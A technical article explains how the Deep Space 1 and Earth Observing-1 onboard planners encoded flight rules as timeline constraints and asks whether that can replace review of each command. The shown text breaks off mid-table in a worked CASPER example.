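# Flight rules as constraints inside onboard spacecraft planners, and whether they can replace review of each command

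## Flight rules, command sequences and what a command review checks

A flight rule is a written limit on how people or software may operate a spacecraft. A typical rule caps how long an instrument may stay switched on. Conventionally, people on the ground write out every command in advance, check the list against the rules with the help of software, and only then send it. NASA tried onboard planners instead on two missions, Deep Space 1 in 1999 and Earth Observing-1 from 2003. An onboard planner is flight software that turns goals into a timed plan of activities without the ground writing the commands. Engineers built the flight rules into each planner's model of the spacecraft so that every plan would satisfy the rules they had encoded.

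If the planner can't produce a plan that breaks a flight rule, then arguably nobody needs to check the commands for broken rules, which would remove a slow, expensive part of flying a spacecraft. How much of the command review this could replace depends on what reviewers were checking for.

### Three rules from one satellite

Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) was an Earth-imaging satellite with two main instruments, Hyperion and the Advanced Land Imager. Three of its operating limits appear in a paper on its autonomy software by Cichy, Chien and colleagues, *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*:

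- Hyperion may stay on for at most 19 minutes.
- The Advanced Land Imager may stay on for at most 60 minutes.
- The instrument covers must be closed whenever the spacecraft manoeuvres, for example when it turns to point at a new target.

The time limits exist because the instruments overheat. The cover rule exists because a turn could sweep an open instrument across the Sun.

Each rule is a rough substitute for the danger it guards against. The rule on covers forbids even a harmless turn that never comes near the Sun if the covers are open. The danger to Hyperion is high temperature, which EO-1 monitored separately onboard. *Preliminary Report on Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events* (Hayden and Tumer, 2005) lists a monitor that shuts Hyperion down when part of its electronics reads above 55°C for more than three telemetry packets. The 19-minute rule limits operating time instead,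 which a reviewer can check in advance by subtracting the switch-on time from the switch-off time. A list of commands doesn't show what the temperature will be.

Most flight rules help operators avoid problems that engineers found during development and didn't fully fix before launch, or design quirks they decided to live with, according to the documentation for *FRESH*, a rule checker from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Other rules come from a search for hazards. For Space Shuttle dockings, Hayden and Tumer give the example of a hazard report warning that exhaust from the Shuttle's thrusters could break a solar array on the space station, which can lead to a flight rule requiring operators to verify that the arrays face away.

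According to JPL's documentation, nearly all flight rules reduce, at least in part, to a few patterns: don't send command X in condition Y, don't send X with certain arguments in that condition, and don't send X within so many seconds of command Z. The cover rule fits the first pattern well. The Hyperion limit fits less well, because a late or missing switch-off command breaks it. A computer can easily find commands and read their arguments, but judging the condition is hard, especially when it depends on something rare or open-ended that happened to the spacecraft that day. A person who has been following the mission can often judge such a condition at once.

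### How commands reach a spacecraft

*Mission Operations with Autonomy*, by Rabideau, Chien and colleagues, describes EO-1's original routine, a good example of conventional commanding. It started with a list of places the satellite would pass over in the coming week. EO-1 could photograph only one or two of the many targets in view on each orbit, so people chose among them based on who had requested the image, whether the customer had paid, and whether the event on the ground would last until the following week. They also chose when to transmit the images to Earth, since the onboard recorder could hold only a handful.

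A mission planner then added the supporting activities. Each image needed a turn towards the target and a turn back to face straight down, plus commands to keep the spinning wheels that turned the spacecraft from jittering during the exposure. A scheduling program flagged conflicts among these activities, and the planner resolved each one by hand. A second program turned the result into a command sequence, a timed list of commands for the spacecraft to execute. Controllers typically prepared each day's sequence the day before and sent it as late as they reasonably could, because a one-day prediction of the orbit is more accurate than a one-week prediction. The sequence was difficult to change once it was on board.

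Interplanetary missions use command lists that run for longer. According to *Chapter 15* of NASA's introduction to space flight, which covers the cruise between planets, engineers and scientists supply commands for their own equipment, and a sequence team assembles them into a list that typically runs for a week, a month or more. Near a flyby, the spacecraft may execute a very long list in a few hours.

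The spacecraft executes each command in the sequence at its scheduled time, even if the conditions people assumed when they wrote it no longer hold. Basic flight software can reject a command that would endanger the spacecraft, but in this arrangement it doesn't rewrite the plan.

### What a reviewer is looking for

In per-command review, people use software tools to check every command in a sequence before it is sent. This is worth the effort because, according to NASA's *Europa Clipper Uses New Software Assurance Process* (2015), errors in the files that carry commands can end a mission.

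A single mission can have thousands of flight rules, too many to check by eye. Horvath, Alkalaj and colleagues (1994) were already designing software to take over what they called "tedious, resource-consuming constraint checking of commands". FRESH filters the rules. If a command isn't in the day's sequence, the program can clear a rule that forbids sending it under some condition, and nobody has to check the condition. That commonly leaves 20 to 50 rules for people to review.

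Engineers also use simulation. Hayden and Tumer describe how JPL checks flight rules together with limits on power, data rate and temperature for mission-critical sequences. JPL's practice also requires a run on a ground testbed for any non-standard stretch of a sequence that engineers have not already validated. A single command that doesn't normally belong in a stretch makes it non-standard. So in the review that an onboard planner would replace, software already did much of the rule checking, and people dealt with whatever it couldn't settle.

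The most obvious fault in a command sequence is a broken flight rule, as when a sequence switches Hyperion on and doesn't switch it off until 25 minutes later. Programs are better at finding this kind of fault than any other.

A legal command can also carry a wrong parameter. *Command Errors*, a technical document on spacecraft commanding, lists several mistakes that onboard fault protection cannot protect against, including incorrect inputs to manoeuvres, incorrect observation times, and sequences that fail to set a parameter introduced in a new version of the flight software. If someone had given EO-1 the wrong angle for a turn, the satellite could have photographed the wrong patch of ground even with its covers, timing and temperatures all in order.

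A sequence can also have the wrong intent, meaning that every command is valid but the sequence is not what anybody wanted. NASA's chapter mentions operators picking the wrong file because several have similar names. *Managing the Risk of Command File Errors* (Meshkat and Bryant, 2013) gives JPL's definition of a command file error, which includes a file that someone should have sent but didn't. Checking the existing files against the flight rules will not reveal a missing one, so somebody has to know what the mission was supposed to do that day.

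Finally, commands and automatic responses that each look reasonable can interact badly. Hayden and Tumer cite an analysis of 21 NASA mishaps which suggests that unintended interactions between subsystems had become a significant cause since 1997. Their report includes the case of NEAR, a mission to the asteroid Eros. When the spacecraft started its engine to enter orbit, the normal jolt of ignition exceeded a safety threshold that engineers had set too low, so the fault protection software aborted the burn. The abort triggered a script that was missing a command, and the spacecraft tumbled and fired its thrusters thousands of times, wasting fuel.

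Of these faults, a planner with encoded rules directly prevents only the broken rule. It may help with some of the others, since software that calculates an angle doesn't mistype it, but that claim needs separate evidence.

Review was not infallible either, so it can't be treated as a perfect standard that a planner has to match. *Analyzing human errors in flight mission operations*, a JPL study of 1,580 anomaly reports from the Voyager and Magellan missions between 1977 and 1991, classed 38 percent of the errors as human. Later, commanding anomalies on four more missions, including Mars Odyssey and Genesis, prompted JPL to re-examine its whole process for sending commands. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2005) credits the resulting nine recommendations with a lower rate of command errors on subsequent missions. It ranks two of them highest, giving every command a clear and unique identifier and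 training the flight team periodically. These figures don't show how many bad commands reviewers caught, so they can't settle how much protection review gave.

### Sending goals instead

Cost was one reason to seek an alternative to conventional operations, which need a large and highly skilled team to build each sequence. The more interesting reasons were the spacecraft's distance from Earth and the operators' limited knowledge.

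Cichy and colleagues estimate that a typical low-orbit satellite has eight contact opportunities a day, of ten minutes each. These total 80 minutes, less than 6 percent of the day. Some deep-space missions are in contact once a week, or once every several weeks. Even during a contact, operators see only part of the spacecraft's state, because storage and transmission capacity limit how much engineering data it can return. Sequence writers therefore have to guess what state the spacecraft will be in when the sequence runs, and they leave margins in case they are wrong.

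They also can't react quickly. If an EO-1 image showed a forest fire, scientists could request another image only after the satellite had transmitted the first and someone had delivered the tapes from the ground station, which often took several more days. If the next sequence was already on board, changing it was typically not worth the risk. Rabideau and colleagues expected software on the satellite to analyse the image and revise the plan within minutes.

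The alternative is goal-based commanding. Operators state what they want done within some period, such as imaging a particular volcano, and onboard software works out which activities are needed and when each should happen. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues) gives the reason: "The operators do not know the exact conditions on the spacecraft". The software has current information, so operators specify the goals exactly and leave the timing to it.

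This changes the position of the reviewer more than it may first appear. When the ground sends goals, no finished command sequence exists yet, so there is nothing to read line by line. A team can run a copy of the planner on the ground and inspect what comes out, but the copy may be solving a different problem. That happened on Deep Space 1. The planner's first search in flight took a different course from the one engineers had seen in ground tests, and they later traced the difference to a file of asteroid targets whose contents differed between the spacecraft and the testbed. The plan was correct all the same. It just wasn't the search anyone had rehearsed. (What the reviewers on these missions ended up checking instead is a story of its own.)

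### The two missions

NASA flew Deep Space 1 under its New Millennium Program, which tested new technologies in space so that other missions could adopt them. One of the twelve technologies aboard was the Remote Agent, a set of artificial intelligence programs for planning, carrying out plans and diagnosing faults. On 17 May 1999 telemetry confirmed that a planned two-day run had started. By about seven the next morning the Remote Agent had failed to shut down the ion engine on schedule, and the team stopped the run that day. A six-hour run on 21 May covered the remaining objectives. The software controlled the spacecraft for little more than a day in total.

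Earth Observing-1 gives a longer record. It launched on 21 November 2000, also under the New Millennium Program, into an orbit 705 kilometres up and one minute behind the satellite Landsat-7, so that scientists could compare images of the same ground. The autonomy software, called the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, was added later. Its planner was CASPER (Continuous Activity Scheduling Planning Execution and Replanning). In July 2003 the satellite executed commands that CASPER had generated on the ground. The team uploaded the full software in August, and it took its first calibration image on its own in October. The first autonomous science observation followed in January 2004. In April the software analysed an image on board and, for the first time, made a follow-up observation in response. From May the team expanded the software's use. CASPER commanded the satellite only during windows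 that operators had cleared for it.

### Planner, executive, flight software

Both missions layered their software in roughly the same way. On EO-1, the top layer was the planner, which scheduled activities such as imaging a target or transmitting data on a scale of tens of minutes. One activity could stand for hundreds of commands. Below the planner was the executive, which carries out a plan by issuing commands and checking their effects. EO-1's executive, a product called Spacecraft Command Language, worked on a scale of seconds. It expanded each activity into commands and rechecked the constraints against the spacecraft's current state just before sending each command.

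The bottom layer, the basic flight software, operated the hardware. It received the executive's commands in the same form as ground commands and treated both alike. It also contained fault protection, the functions that reject dangerous commands and put the spacecraft into a safe state when something goes wrong. One of EO-1's monitors, for instance, triggered safe mode if the instruments pointed within 30 degrees of the Sun.

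The Remote Agent also had a planner and an executive, along with a diagnosis program called Livingstone that inferred the hardware's state. It ran on top of Deep Space 1's ordinary flight software, and a single command from the ground or from fault protection could disable the Remote Agent completely.

EO-1's engineers wanted the layers above fault protection never to command anything hazardous, even where they believed fault protection would catch it, because, as Cichy and colleagues concede, fault protection is not foolproof. They therefore wrote the limits on instruments and covers into the model from which the planner built every plan.

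## Writing flight rules as constraints on timelines

Engineers add a flight rule to a planner's model by restating the English sentence as a relation between periods of time. For example, a rule against taking pictures while the engine runs becomes a requirement that the periods when the camera is working never overlap the periods when the engine is thrusting. A computer can then check the rule by comparing start and end times.

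These constraints, together with the states, resources and activities they refer to, make up the planner's domain model. Deep Space 1's engineers wrote their model in the Domain Description Language and kept it separate from the program that searched for plans. *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, contrasts this with ordinary flight software, in which programmers mix the constraints with the instructions for what to do next. The paper gives two of the encoded rules in English: the spacecraft must not take pictures with its main camera while thrusting, and it must not turn during a communication window with the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of radio antennas for distant spacecraft.

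### Timelines and tokens

A timeline is the planned history of one state or resource, such as what the engine is doing or which way the spacecraft points. A token is one interval on a timeline, during which a state holds or an activity runs. Jónsson, Morris and colleagues (2000), in *Planning in Interplanetary Space*, illustrate this with two timelines that look roughly like this:

```
Engine     |      Idle      |  Thrust(B)  |      Idle      |
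Attitude   | Turn(A,B) |       Point(B)        | Turn(B,C) |
```

The engine is idle, thrusts in direction B and goes idle again. Meanwhile the spacecraft turns from A to B, holds that direction and then turns towards C. The spacecraft points at B the whole time the engine is thrusting, as it should, because otherwise the engine would push it the wrong way.

Jónsson and colleagues define a token as a bundle of four things:

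⟨v, P(x), s, e⟩, with s ≤ e

Here v is the timeline, P is the state or activity, x stands for its parameters (such as the direction of thrust), and s and e are the start and end times, so the duration is e − s. During planning, any of these can be a set of possible values rather than a single one. In the Remote Agent's finished plans, the start and end times could remain ranges, which let the executive adjust the timing to events on board.

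A constraint can also link values within one token. For example, the time needed to take a picture depends on the target's brightness and the camera filter, so a constraint ties the token's start and end times to those two parameters.

The Remote Agent's planner represented both activities and states as tokens, whereas many planners treat them as different kinds of object. Using tokens for both is convenient because an engineer could describe thrusting as either an activity or a state, and the same kind of constraint would cover both descriptions.

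Every ordinary timeline must also hold exactly one token at every moment of the plan. Power was an exception because several activities draw on it at once. The model flown on Deep Space 1 had 18 timelines. Some held goals, some held activities for the executive to carry out, some recorded whether a device was healthy, and a few existed only for the planner's internal bookkeeping.

### Relations between intervals

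In the early 1980s the computer scientist James Allen set out the possible ways for two intervals to stand to each other in time. Three of his relations do much of the work in flight rules:

- A is *before* B if A ends before B starts.
- A *meets* B if A ends at exactly the moment B starts.
- A *contains* B if B starts no earlier than A and ends no later.

Each relation has an inverse. If A meets B, then B is *met by* A, and if A contains B, then B is *contained by* A.

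Allen's relations don't include numbers, but flight rules often do. The Remote Agent therefore used metric versions, which limit the gap between two times. "A is before B by 5 to 10 minutes" becomes 5 ≤ s_B − e_A ≤ 10, and "A meets B" becomes s_B − e_A = 0. A maximum duration limits the gap between the start and end of a single token, so Hyperion's 19-minute limit on Earth Observing-1 could be written as 0 ≤ e − s ≤ 19. A planner can check many such constraints for contradictions very quickly, which is a good reason to fit rules into this form.

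### The general form of a compatibility

The Remote Agent's name for a constraint between tokens was a compatibility. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, give its general form. If token A is in the plan, then some token B must also be in it, and the temporal relation R must hold between them:

A → B ∧ R(A, B)

A token often needs several others, and sometimes there is more than one acceptable arrangement. Jónsson and colleagues allow for this by writing a compatibility as a list of alternatives:

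G = Γ₁ ∨ Γ₂ ∨ … ∨ Γₙ

Each alternative Γ is a set of requirements that must all hold, each of the form "there exists a token T such that…". Every alternative must specify what comes immediately before and after the token on its own timeline. If the list of alternatives is empty, the token can't appear in any plan.

This last feature lets engineers forbid something without writing a prohibition. For example, they might write one compatibility for small turns and another for large turns that need thrusters. If neither covers a small turn made with thrusters, the planner can't put such a turn in a plan.

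A flight rule usually forbids something, whereas a compatibility requires another token to be present. A rule such as "no thrusting may overlap this image" can still be written as a compatibility by requiring every image token to lie inside an engine token that isn't thrusting, such as standby. This works because the engine timeline is always full and holds only one token at a time, so an engine in standby can't also be thrusting.

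The translation can easily be stricter than the rule. Suppose the engine goes from standby to fully off halfway through the image. The engine never thrusts, but no single engine token contains the whole image, so the planner would reject a harmless plan. To avoid this, the modeller needs a way to refer to an unbroken run of tokens. Deep Space 1's language used the keyword MULTIPLE for such a run and SINGLE for one token.

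### The Idle_Segment compatibility, clause by clause

Feather and Smith, in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles* (1999), print one of the simpler compatibilities in full. It concerns the schedule of Deep Space 1's ion engine, which the model labels SEP, for solar electric propulsion. The schedule consists of thrust segments and idle segments, and this compatibility applies to the idle ones. In a plainer notation than the original, it amounts to this:

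```
For each Idle_Segment on the timeline SEP_Schedule:
    duration: from 1 to infinity
    AND
        meets a Thrust_Segment (any, any) on SEP_Schedule
        met by a Thrust_Segment (any, any) on SEP_Schedule
```

The top line selects the tokens the constraint applies to. The original includes the keyword SINGLE in this line, so the pattern matches one idle interval at a time.

The duration clause sets a minimum of one time unit, which rules out pointless idle segments of zero length. The maximum is infinity, so the clause sets no upper limit. To limit how long the engine can stay idle, an engineer would replace infinity with a number.

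The "meets" clause requires the idle segment to end exactly when a thrust segment starts. A thrust segment has two parameters, presumably the direction and level of thrust, since Smith and colleagues list those as the arguments of an engine segment in the model's goals. Both are wildcards here, so any direction and level are allowed.

The "met by" clause is the mirror image, in which some thrust segment must end at exactly the moment the idle segment starts. AND makes both clauses compulsory. In logical notation, the pair reads:

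∀x [Idle(x) → ∃y (Thrust(y) ∧ end(x) = start(y))]

∀x [Idle(x) → ∃z (Thrust(z) ∧ end(z) = start(x))]

According to a comment in the code, the purpose is to leave no gaps between segments. Though the comment doesn't mention it, the clauses also require a thrust segment immediately after each idle segment, so two idle segments can't be consecutive. This compatibility does allow consecutive thrust segments.

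Constraints that extend past the end of a plan need special treatment. A Deep Space 1 plan covered a limited period, such as a week. If the last segment was idle, the thrust segment that should follow it lay outside the plan. Feather and Smith's checking software counted such a constraint as satisfied within the plan but left a condition for the next plan to meet.

A plan with no idle segments also satisfies the compatibility. Any constraint of the form "if A, then B" applies only when A is in the plan, so it can't make the spacecraft do A in the first place. Operators had to state required activities as goals, which for Deep Space 1 included an hour of navigation work every day.

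### Thrusting and turning

Idle_Segment keeps a schedule tidy and doesn't obviously protect any hardware. Bernard and colleagues print a compatibility that looks much more like a flight rule. It applies to SEP_Thrusting, the token for an engine that is actually producing thrust, and it has four requirements:

- Thrusting adds 2,416 watts to the power in use.
- The token must lie inside a Constant_Pointing token with the same heading.
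- A standby token must come immediately before it.
- A standby token must come immediately after it.

The thrusting token and the pointing token both use the variable "heading". This forces the two values to be equal, so the spacecraft has to point in the direction it is thrusting.

The planner uses these requirements to build plans as well as to restrict them. If it adds a thrusting token and the plan contains no suitable pointing token, it has to add one. The pointing token has its own compatibility, which requires a turn beforehand, and the turn requires an earlier direction to start from. A single rule about running the engine can therefore add a chain of supporting activities, each of which someone writing a command sequence by hand would have to remember.

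The language couldn't determine by itself how long a turn would take or whether it was allowed, because both depend on the directions the spacecraft turns from and to and on when the turn begins. The planner got both answers by calling the attitude control software, which controls where the spacecraft points. Whether the turn was allowed became a parameter of the turn token, and the pointing compatibility accepted only turns with the value LEGAL. Anyone reviewing the model would see that turns had to be legal but would have to look in the attitude control software to find out what made a turn legal.

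The printed compatibility for pointing also appears to contain a mistake. Its last clause should name the turn that follows, but it names another pointing token and gives it a turn's arguments. The mistake may well have been introduced in preparing the report and never existed in the flight model, but it is easy to miss.

Bernard and colleagues argue that engineers can understand and verify rules in this form much more easily than rules buried in conventional flight software. That is plausible, since the rules are at least in one place. But Feather and Smith report that the verification expert on their project, who wasn't a planner specialist, needed an intensive coaching session before he could work with the notation, and more help later. He also had no background in spacecraft engineering, so we can't infer from his experience how a propulsion engineer would have fared. Still, his difficulty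 suggests that having the rules in one place doesn't make them readable to everyone who might need to review them.

### Activities with reservations

Earth Observing-1's planner, CASPER, expressed rules differently. Tran, Chien and colleagues explain in *Flight Software Issues in Onboard Automated Planning* (2004) that CASPER's core came from ASPEN, a ground-based planning system. The basic object in ASPEN's language is an activity, such as recording an image or transmitting data. States and resources still have timelines, but the modeller lists the claims each activity makes on them instead of describing them with the same kind of token as the activities.

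Such a claim is a reservation. It can take a few forms:

- *must_be* requires a state to have a certain value while the activity runs.
- *change_to* sets a state to a new value.
- *use* takes an amount of a resource.

The rule on instrument covers can be written this way. A manoeuvre carries a reservation that the covers must be closed, so the planner may place it only where the covers' timeline has the value "closed".

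Cichy and colleagues show part of the definition of the activity that starts a recording on the satellite's solid-state recorder. The recorder can hold at most 63 files. The activity's parameter wfl gives the number of new files it will create, and the activity reserves that many from the recorder's file count. A second reservation changes the recorder's mode to "record" when the activity finishes, so a later activity that needs a recording in progress can require that mode.

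Suppose the recorder already holds 60 files and a new observation would create four. The total would be 64, one more than the recorder can hold, so the planner would have to resolve the conflict, perhaps by delaying the observation until the satellite has transmitted some files to Earth and deleted them. The limit of 63 is set on the recorder, and every activity that creates files adds to the same total, so modellers don't have to repeat the limit in each activity. They do have to make each activity reserve the right amount. If they forget the reservation on one activity, the planner won't count its files.

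An activity can also have a decomposition, which breaks it into smaller activities and states how they relate in time. Collecting science data with EO-1 meant calibrating the instruments, setting the hardware to the right modes and recording from both Hyperion and the Advanced Land Imager. The planner kept breaking activities down until it could usefully track states and resources.

Cichy and colleagues used decomposition to encode limits on how long instruments can stay on. A high-level activity breaks down into a switch-on and a switch-off, which can't be further apart than the limit allows. The planner therefore can't schedule the switch-on through this activity and leave out the switch-off. Modellers also have to check that no other activity can switch the instrument on without also scheduling a switch-off, because that would remove the protection.

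The two planners also treated time differently. The Remote Agent's plans could leave a start time open within a range. ASPEN gave each activity a fixed time because traditional software for executing commands can't handle a range, according to a summary in Tech Briefs, a magazine about NASA technology. The same summary reports that someone with an operations background and no expertise in planning successfully built ASPEN models for two missions, one of them EO-1. This is better evidence of usability than a designer's opinion, though one person is a small sample.

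### Common rules and their constraints

Together, the two styles cover most of the simple patterns in flight rules. The table's example of a forbidden overlap uses the translation worked out above, and the other constraints follow the published models. EO-1's operators supplied spreadsheets of timing constraints for the last kind, often with start times measured from when a ground station acquires or loses the satellite's signal.

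| Kind of rule | Example | Constraint that expresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum duration | Hyperion stays on for at most 19 minutes (EO-1) | An activity decomposes into a switch-on and a switch-off no more than 19 minutes apart |
| Forbidden overlap | The camera takes no images during thrusting (Deep Space 1) | Each image token lies inside an engine token that isn't thrusting |
| Required prior state | The ion engine starts thrusting only from standby (Deep Space 1) | A standby token meets the thrusting token |
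| Resource ceiling | The recorder holds at most 63 files (EO-1) | Each recording reserves the number of files it will create from a shared total |
| Ordering relative to a ground contact | Transmission starts at a set time after the station acquires the signal (EO-1) | A temporal constraint fixes the gap between acquisition of signal and the start of transmission |

### What the languages could not state directly

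Jónsson and colleagues explain that a constraint between two tokens could in principle take any form, but the designers of the Remote Agent's planner deliberately allowed only two. A constraint could require parameters of different tokens to be equal, or it could limit the distance between their start and end times. This restriction let the planner work out the consequences of each decision efficiently, which mattered on a 25 MHz processor that also had to run the rest of the spacecraft.

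Modellers therefore had to split some rules into several constraints. Feather and Smith describe "fairly obvious" constraints that couldn't be expressed directly in the planner's language, so the writers replaced each one by hand with several that together had the intended effect. This weakens the claim that a planner with encoded rules can't break a flight rule. The planner enforces the separate constraints, but people have to judge whether they add up to the original rule, and they can leave out a case or write two constraints that interact unexpectedly. To guard against such errors, Feather and Smith wrote some of the original rules as single queries in a separate checking program, whose language was less restricted because the program only had to examine finished plans.

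Totals were a particular nuisance. One of Deep Space 1's goals was to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. An operator can understand that at once, but no relation between two tokens expresses it, because the limit applies to the sum of all the thrusting in the plan. The modellers solved this with an extra timeline that kept a running total. In Jónsson and colleagues' example, the plan has a limit of 100 units and contains three periods of thrusting, lasting 40, 40 and 20. The tokens on the extra timeline carry the totals before and after each period:

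```
Thrusting             40          40           20
Accumulated thrust    0 → 40      40 → 80      80 → 100
```

A constraint inside each token calculates the running total, and the link between neighbouring tokens carries that total to the next one. The planner can't add a thrusting period that would take the total above 100.

This works, but it looks little like the English rule. Feather and Smith give an example of a constraint that seems to be part of the same mechanism. Every Max_Thrust_Time interval whose first parameter is 100 must end an Accumulated_Thrust_Time interval with four particular parameter values, one of which is WHILE_NOT_THRUSTING. To confirm the limit on engine time, a propulsion engineer would have to understand how several such constraints work together.

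Power limits required another kind of token, because many activities draw power at once and an ordinary timeline holds only one token at a time. Jónsson and colleagues describe tokens that could overlap on the same timeline, each representing a demand for power. Wherever several overlapped, the planner checked that their combined demand didn't exceed the supply. CASPER's reservations made such rules simpler to write.

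Some rules also needed information from a distant part of the plan. A constraint could compare only the tokens it mentioned, so modellers added parameters to carry a value from one token to the next, to where the rule needed it. Smith and colleagues identify this as the most common reason for new parameters, though some served the search rather than a rule. Each addition could force testers to revise their input files. The team eventually introduced "private" parameters, which the software filled in automatically, and this cut the number of disruptive changes from 30 to 10.

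Some rules that the language could express were still impractical. Jónsson and colleagues found that some logically correct models made the planner search at length to establish simple facts, such as whether a token was the first in a series. They added variables to guide the search, but these had nothing to do with how the spacecraft worked and made the model fragile, especially early in the project. The domain model was supposed to keep the flight rules separate from everything else, and with these variables in it, that separation was not complete.

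This makes it hard to compare the model with a list of flight rules by counting constraints. Jónsson and colleagues' summary of the flown model lists 48 constraints across its subsystems. Feather and Smith counted more than 200 by treating each lowest-level clause as a separate constraint. Neither figure is the number of English sentences the engineers started with.

### Later languages

NASA's next planner loosened the restriction. In *A Framework for Dynamic Constraint Reasoning using Procedural Constraints*, Jónsson and Frank built in only equality, inequality and distances in time. For any other constraint, the modeller writes a small program that takes the values still possible for each quantity and removes those the constraint rules out.

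Their example is the fuel a burn uses, which depends on its thrust level and duration. The relationship is rarely linear, partly because the engine has to warm up, and the earlier forms couldn't express it. In the new framework, a procedure rules out high thrust levels and long durations when little fuel remains, and calculates the fuel used once the planner has chosen a level and a duration.

Such a procedure must never remove a value that belongs to a valid solution, and it must detect a violation once every value is fixed. Even then, the planner in this framework can't freely choose the values of continuous quantities like fuel. Those values have to follow from choices among a finite set of options.

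The added expressiveness makes the rules harder to review. A bound on the time between two events is short enough to check by reading it, but a procedure is code that can have bugs, and the planner's guarantee now depends on that code being right. The Remote Agent's calls to the attitude control software already had this drawback, and the newer framework makes such calls the normal way to write a difficult rule.

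This line of work led to EUROPA, a planning framework from NASA's Ames Research Center, and its modelling language NDDL (New Domain Description Language). NDDL keeps timelines, tokens and Allen's relations, and EUROPA has built-in resource types, so modellers no longer have to invent special tokens for resources such as power. ANML (Action Notation Modeling Language), also from Ames, brings the two older styles closer together. Its actions have conditions and effects at stated times, much like CASPER's reservations, and can be broken down into smaller actions.

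ASPEN's own language has functional dependencies, which calculate one parameter of an activity from others. It is less suited to procedures whose number of steps varies almost without limit, because a decomposition is easiest to write when the modeller knows the steps in advance.

In all these languages, a rule can refer only to what the modeller has represented. CASPER could enforce the 19-minute limit on Hyperion because its model contained the switch-on and switch-off times. To enforce the temperature limit behind that rule, it would have needed a timeline for temperature and a way to predict how fast the instrument heats up. It could then have planned longer observations when the instrument was cold and shorter ones when it was already warm, but the safety of those plans would have depended on the accuracy of the prediction.

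## How a planner builds plans that break no encoded rule

Once engineers have written the flight rules into a domain model, the planner has to find a plan that satisfies all of them. The Remote Agent's planner started with an incomplete plan and filled in the gaps, undoing earlier choices when they led to a contradiction. CASPER started with a schedule that might break many rules and kept changing it until it broke none.

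### Filling in an incomplete plan

The Remote Agent's planner received a set of goals and the state the spacecraft would be in when the plan began. Jónsson and colleagues treat this input as a plan that is still full of flaws, where a flaw is anything the planner has yet to settle. A flaw can take four forms:

- A variable, such as the direction of a turn, still has several possible values, and the planner has to narrow them down.
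- A token has no place on a timeline yet, and the planner has to insert it between two others.
- A compatibility offers several alternatives, and the planner has to pick one.
- A compatibility requires another token, and the planner has to find a suitable one in the plan or add it.

The planner fixes one flaw at a time, and each fix often creates new ones. After each step it propagates the constraints, removing the values that each variable can no longer take. If a variable has no values left, the plan contains a contradiction that further additions can't remove. The planner then backtracks by undoing its most recent choice and trying another option. If no options remain, it goes back to the choice before that.

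Suppose a plan covers 60 minutes. The spacecraft starts out pointing in direction A, where it must take a 10-minute image, and it must also thrust for 40 minutes in direction B. Turning between the two directions takes 10 minutes.

1. The planner places the thrusting token. Thrusting requires the spacecraft to point towards B, which requires a turn from A, so the planner adds tokens for both.
2. It propagates the times. The turn can't finish before minute 10, so thrusting can't start before then. Thrusting must also start by minute 20 to finish within the plan.
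3. It places the image after the thrusting and adds a turn back to A.
4. It propagates again. Thrusting ends at minute 50 at the earliest, the turn back at minute 60 and the image at minute 70. The plan ends at minute 60, so the image has no possible end time.
5. It backtracks and places the image before the turn to B. The image now runs from minute 0 to 10, the turn from 10 to 20 and the thrusting from 20 to 60, and everything fits.

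After each step, the planner also checks whether it can stop. It accepts a plan if the times are consistent, every token has the other tokens that its compatibility requires, and every variable except the times has a single value. It returns the first plan that passes and doesn't look for a better one.

This procedure couldn't produce the plans that Deep Space 1 needed on its own, because by default it chose among its options at random. Engineers wrote search rules that set which flaws to settle first and which options to try first. One rule covered getting the camera ready, which the model allowed only after the camera turned on. The planner would first try to add a turning-on token in the earliest free gap, then try to use one already in the plan, and as a last resort assume that the camera had turned on before the plan began.

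With these rules, the planner built a plan of 154 tokens in 649 search steps. It would have needed about 415 if it had never made a wrong choice. Planning was still slow on the flight computer. Chien, Knight and colleagues (2000) write in *Using Iterative Repair to Improve the Responsiveness of Planning and Scheduling* that a three-day plan took about four hours to build, using roughly a quarter of the processor.

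### Repairing a schedule

Chien and Knight's team built the CASPER planner to respond within seconds or tens of seconds. It used iterative repair. *Understanding Algorithm Performance on an Oversubscribed Scheduling Application* (2011) mentions earlier uses of this technique in scheduling Hubble Space Telescope observations and Space Shuttle payloads.

Rabideau, Knight and colleagues, in *Iterative Repair Planning for Spacecraft Operations Using the ASPEN System*, describe the loop that CASPER inherited from ASPEN, which runs roughly as follows:

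1. Compare the schedule with the model and list every conflict, meaning every place where the schedule violates a constraint.
2. Pick one conflict.
3. Pick a repair method that suits it, such as moving, adding or deleting an activity.
4. Pick the activity to change and any details, such as its new start time.
5. Make the change, work out its effects and list the conflicts again.
6. Stop if no conflicts remain or time has run out. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

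ASPEN recognised ten types of conflict. Six were violations, such as using too much of a resource or needing a state the spacecraft wouldn't be in. The other four were gaps in the schedule, such as a parameter with no value or an activity the planner hadn't yet broken down into smaller ones. Because gaps counted as conflicts, the same loop could build a plan from a list of goals or fix a single problem in an existing plan.

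Each conflict came with information about how to fix it. Suppose activity A must end between 10 and 60 seconds before activity B starts, but B starts too early. ASPEN would identify both activities as ones it could move and calculate the start times that would satisfy the constraint. It would then rank the choices using heuristics, or rules of thumb, supplied by the user.

The loop kept no record of earlier schedules or failed repairs. Each repair therefore took little computation, but the planner could repeat a change that hadn't helped, and it wasn't guaranteed to eventually try every combination. Rabideau and colleagues accepted this because, in their experience, such guarantees were "not worth the required overhead".

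CASPER also repeated the loop as events on the spacecraft departed from the plan. *Using Autonomy Flight Software to Improve Science Return on Earth Observing One* (Chien, Sherwood and colleagues, 2005) describes a common case in which the instruments recorded for several seconds longer than planned, leaving less free space on the recorder than CASPER had predicted. CASPER replaced its prediction with the measured value and, if this caused a conflict later in the schedule, started repairing the schedule again.

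### A worked example with five activities and a nearly full recorder

The following example shows how CASPER handles two of Earth Observing-1's rules: the recorder holds at most 63 files, and the instrument covers must be closed during a manoeuvre. The schedule and its numbers are invented for illustration.

The recorder already holds 61 files. Image A is of a particular target, and the satellite has to turn back to face straight down afterward. Image B is a calibration image of open ocean, so its timing is flexible. Each image creates two files when it starts. One downlink, a transmission of stored data to the ground, frees ten files when it ends. Times are in minutes.

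| Activity | Start | End | What it requires or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers open for image A | 8 | 20 | Covers are open, and closed again at the end |
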